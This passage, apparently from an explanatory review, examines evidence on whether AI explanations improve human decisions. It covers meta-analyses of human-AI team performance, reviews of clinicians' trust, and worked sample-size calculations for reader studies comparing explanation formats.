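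The evidence does not fully support that advice for explanation formats. The researchers recorded only whether an explanation was present, so they counted a heat map and a paragraph as the same thing. They were also partly comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have had harder tasks or weaker AI. The confidence intervals for the four estimates are all at least 0.2 wide, and the first two are about 0.4 wide, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

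Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, experiments on lay people may underestimate how well professionals use advice, at least where the professionals are still better than the AI.

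The same three researchers have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract the numbers. This time, experiments with explanations showed a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also compared people who had AI and explanations with people who had no AI, rather than with people who had the same AI without explanations, so better models could account for the larger gain.

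Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), which is another reason not to assume that results from lay people apply to professionals. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A second AI model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, the researchers say the pipeline needs larger, independent checks.

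| Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Comparison | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 11 | Explained advice against plain advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 33 | Explained advice against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
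| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

### Reviews of health professionals

Two reviews focus on medicine, but neither pools its results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of practising clinicians. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two that they could increase or decrease it, and three found no effect or reached no conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

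A tally like this counts every study equally, although one had two participants and another had 295. It also doesn't show how explanations affected decisions. One of the "no effect" studies was the X-ray experiment by Gaube and others, in which visual explanations made non-specialist doctors more accurate without changing their trust. The 106 radiologists in the experiment showed no clear gain in accuracy (p = 0.12). One of the mixed results came from the experiment by Naiseh and others on chemotherapy prescriptions. Its 41 clinicians were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect advice.

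In an earlier study by the same team, 16 physicians and pharmacists discussed how they used explanations. Some skipped them because they were slow to read or seemed redundant. Others misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already thought. Counting the studies that found more or less trust would not reveal either problem.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies, 75 of which mainly involved people with medical training, so they avoided the shortage of professionals. They also recorded whether each explanation was visual, textual or both, and whether users could interact with it. But only four studies explicitly compared several methods of explanation, which left few comparisons to pool. About half of the quantitative studies (21) also had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of these acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

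Most of the studies did not report how much their participants knew about AI. Of 116 participant groups, only nine were known to have expertise in both medicine and AI. Reviewers therefore could not use these studies to test whether a SHAP chart works better for doctors who understand the method. Mueller and colleagues had recommended in 2019 that AI researchers describe their participants, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

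### What an average hides

Reviewers often count very different things as explanations. Schemmer and colleagues included displays of the AI's confidence, and apparently two of their 11 comparisons with plain advice tested only that. Many other experimenters use a prediction with a confidence figure as the control condition, so the same display could count as an explanation in one study and as the control in another.

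Pooled accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow any advice raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. A pooled gain could therefore come entirely from experiments where explanations increased over-reliance without helping anyone recognise an error.

Lay participants can also dominate the average. If 90% of the weight comes from experiments with lay participants, with an effect of 0.05, and 10% from those with professionals, with an effect of 0.35, the pooled effect is 0.08. A hospital that relied on that figure would conclude that explanations have little effect, even though they helped the professionals.

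It is unclear how many of the results in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues came from professionals. Their supplementary table lists 235 results from experts and 164 from crowd workers, which add up to more than the analysis's total of 370. The counts for experts and non-experts have probably been swapped, which would leave 135 from experts. The estimated difference between humans working with AI and the better of the human or AI alone was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, but the interval for experts, −0.51 to 0.04, included zero.

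The rules for including studies also exclude some relevant experiments. Schemmer and colleagues and both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues required a measure of how people performed without AI. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and others had no group working without AI, so it would not qualify for any of the three, although it is one of the few direct comparisons of text and heat maps among medically trained users. Schemmer and colleagues also excluded experiments in which each person used several displays, because participants might learn from one display to the next. This precaution is reasonable, but it rules out a design that suits studies of professionals, who are hard to recruit.

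### How many readers a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new format raises doctors' accuracy from 70% to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real (80% *power*) and use the usual 5% threshold for significance. If every judgement were independent, they would need:

judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

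The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen threshold and power. The middle part measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance.

Judgements by the same doctor are not independent, because a skilled doctor tends to be right more often on every case. Researchers therefore multiply the total by:

1 + (cases per reader − 1) × correlation between a reader's answers

With 20 cases per reader and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The study therefore needs about 2,430 judgements, or 122 readers, in each group. Comparing four displays would take 488 readers, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The radiologists' trial by Spitzer and others had 23 to 30 readers per group, and the skin experiment by Xu and others had about 19 physicians.

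Giving each reader more cases helps less than one might expect:

| Cases per reader | Readers per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 1,810 |
| 20 | 122 | 2,440 |
| 50 | 87 | 4,350 |
| 100 | 75 | 7,500 |

However many cases they read, the study would still need at least 63 readers per group.

Over-reliance is harder to measure, because only the cases with wrong advice count. If the AI is wrong in 30% of the 20 cases, each reader provides six useful judgements. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 45% would then take about 325 readers per group. An experiment large enough to compare average accuracy could therefore be far too small to show which format leads to less over-reliance.

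### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a trial of two formats has 24 readers per group, each judging 20 cases, and both groups are right 70% of the time. With the same correlation, the 480 judgements in each group carry only as much information as about 246 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +8 points. The trial therefore doesn't show that the formats work equally well, because either one could still lead to eight fewer errors per 100 cases than the other.

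With 122 readers per group, the interval would shrink to about 3.6 points either way, which would rule out a 5-point difference. To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that margin. Five trials with 24 readers per group would together have 120 per group, but researchers could pool them to answer the question only if the trials compared the same formats on similar tasks.

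A study needs fewer readers if each one uses every format, as Kayser's 85 participants did. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, because the researchers compare each reader's results across formats. If format affects all readers in much the same way, a comparison of two formats with 20 cases per format would need about 60 readers in total instead of 244. However, each reader has to judge twice as many cases. The researchers also have to vary the order of the formats and which cases appear with each one, because otherwise the effects of practice or easier cases could look like a benefit of the format.

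These calculations account for differences between readers but not between cases. If every doctor sees the same 20 X-rays and the AI's advice is wrong on only six, recruiting more doctors gives a more precise answer about those six images. To learn whether a format helps with the AI's errors in general, researchers also need more cases where the AI is wrong.
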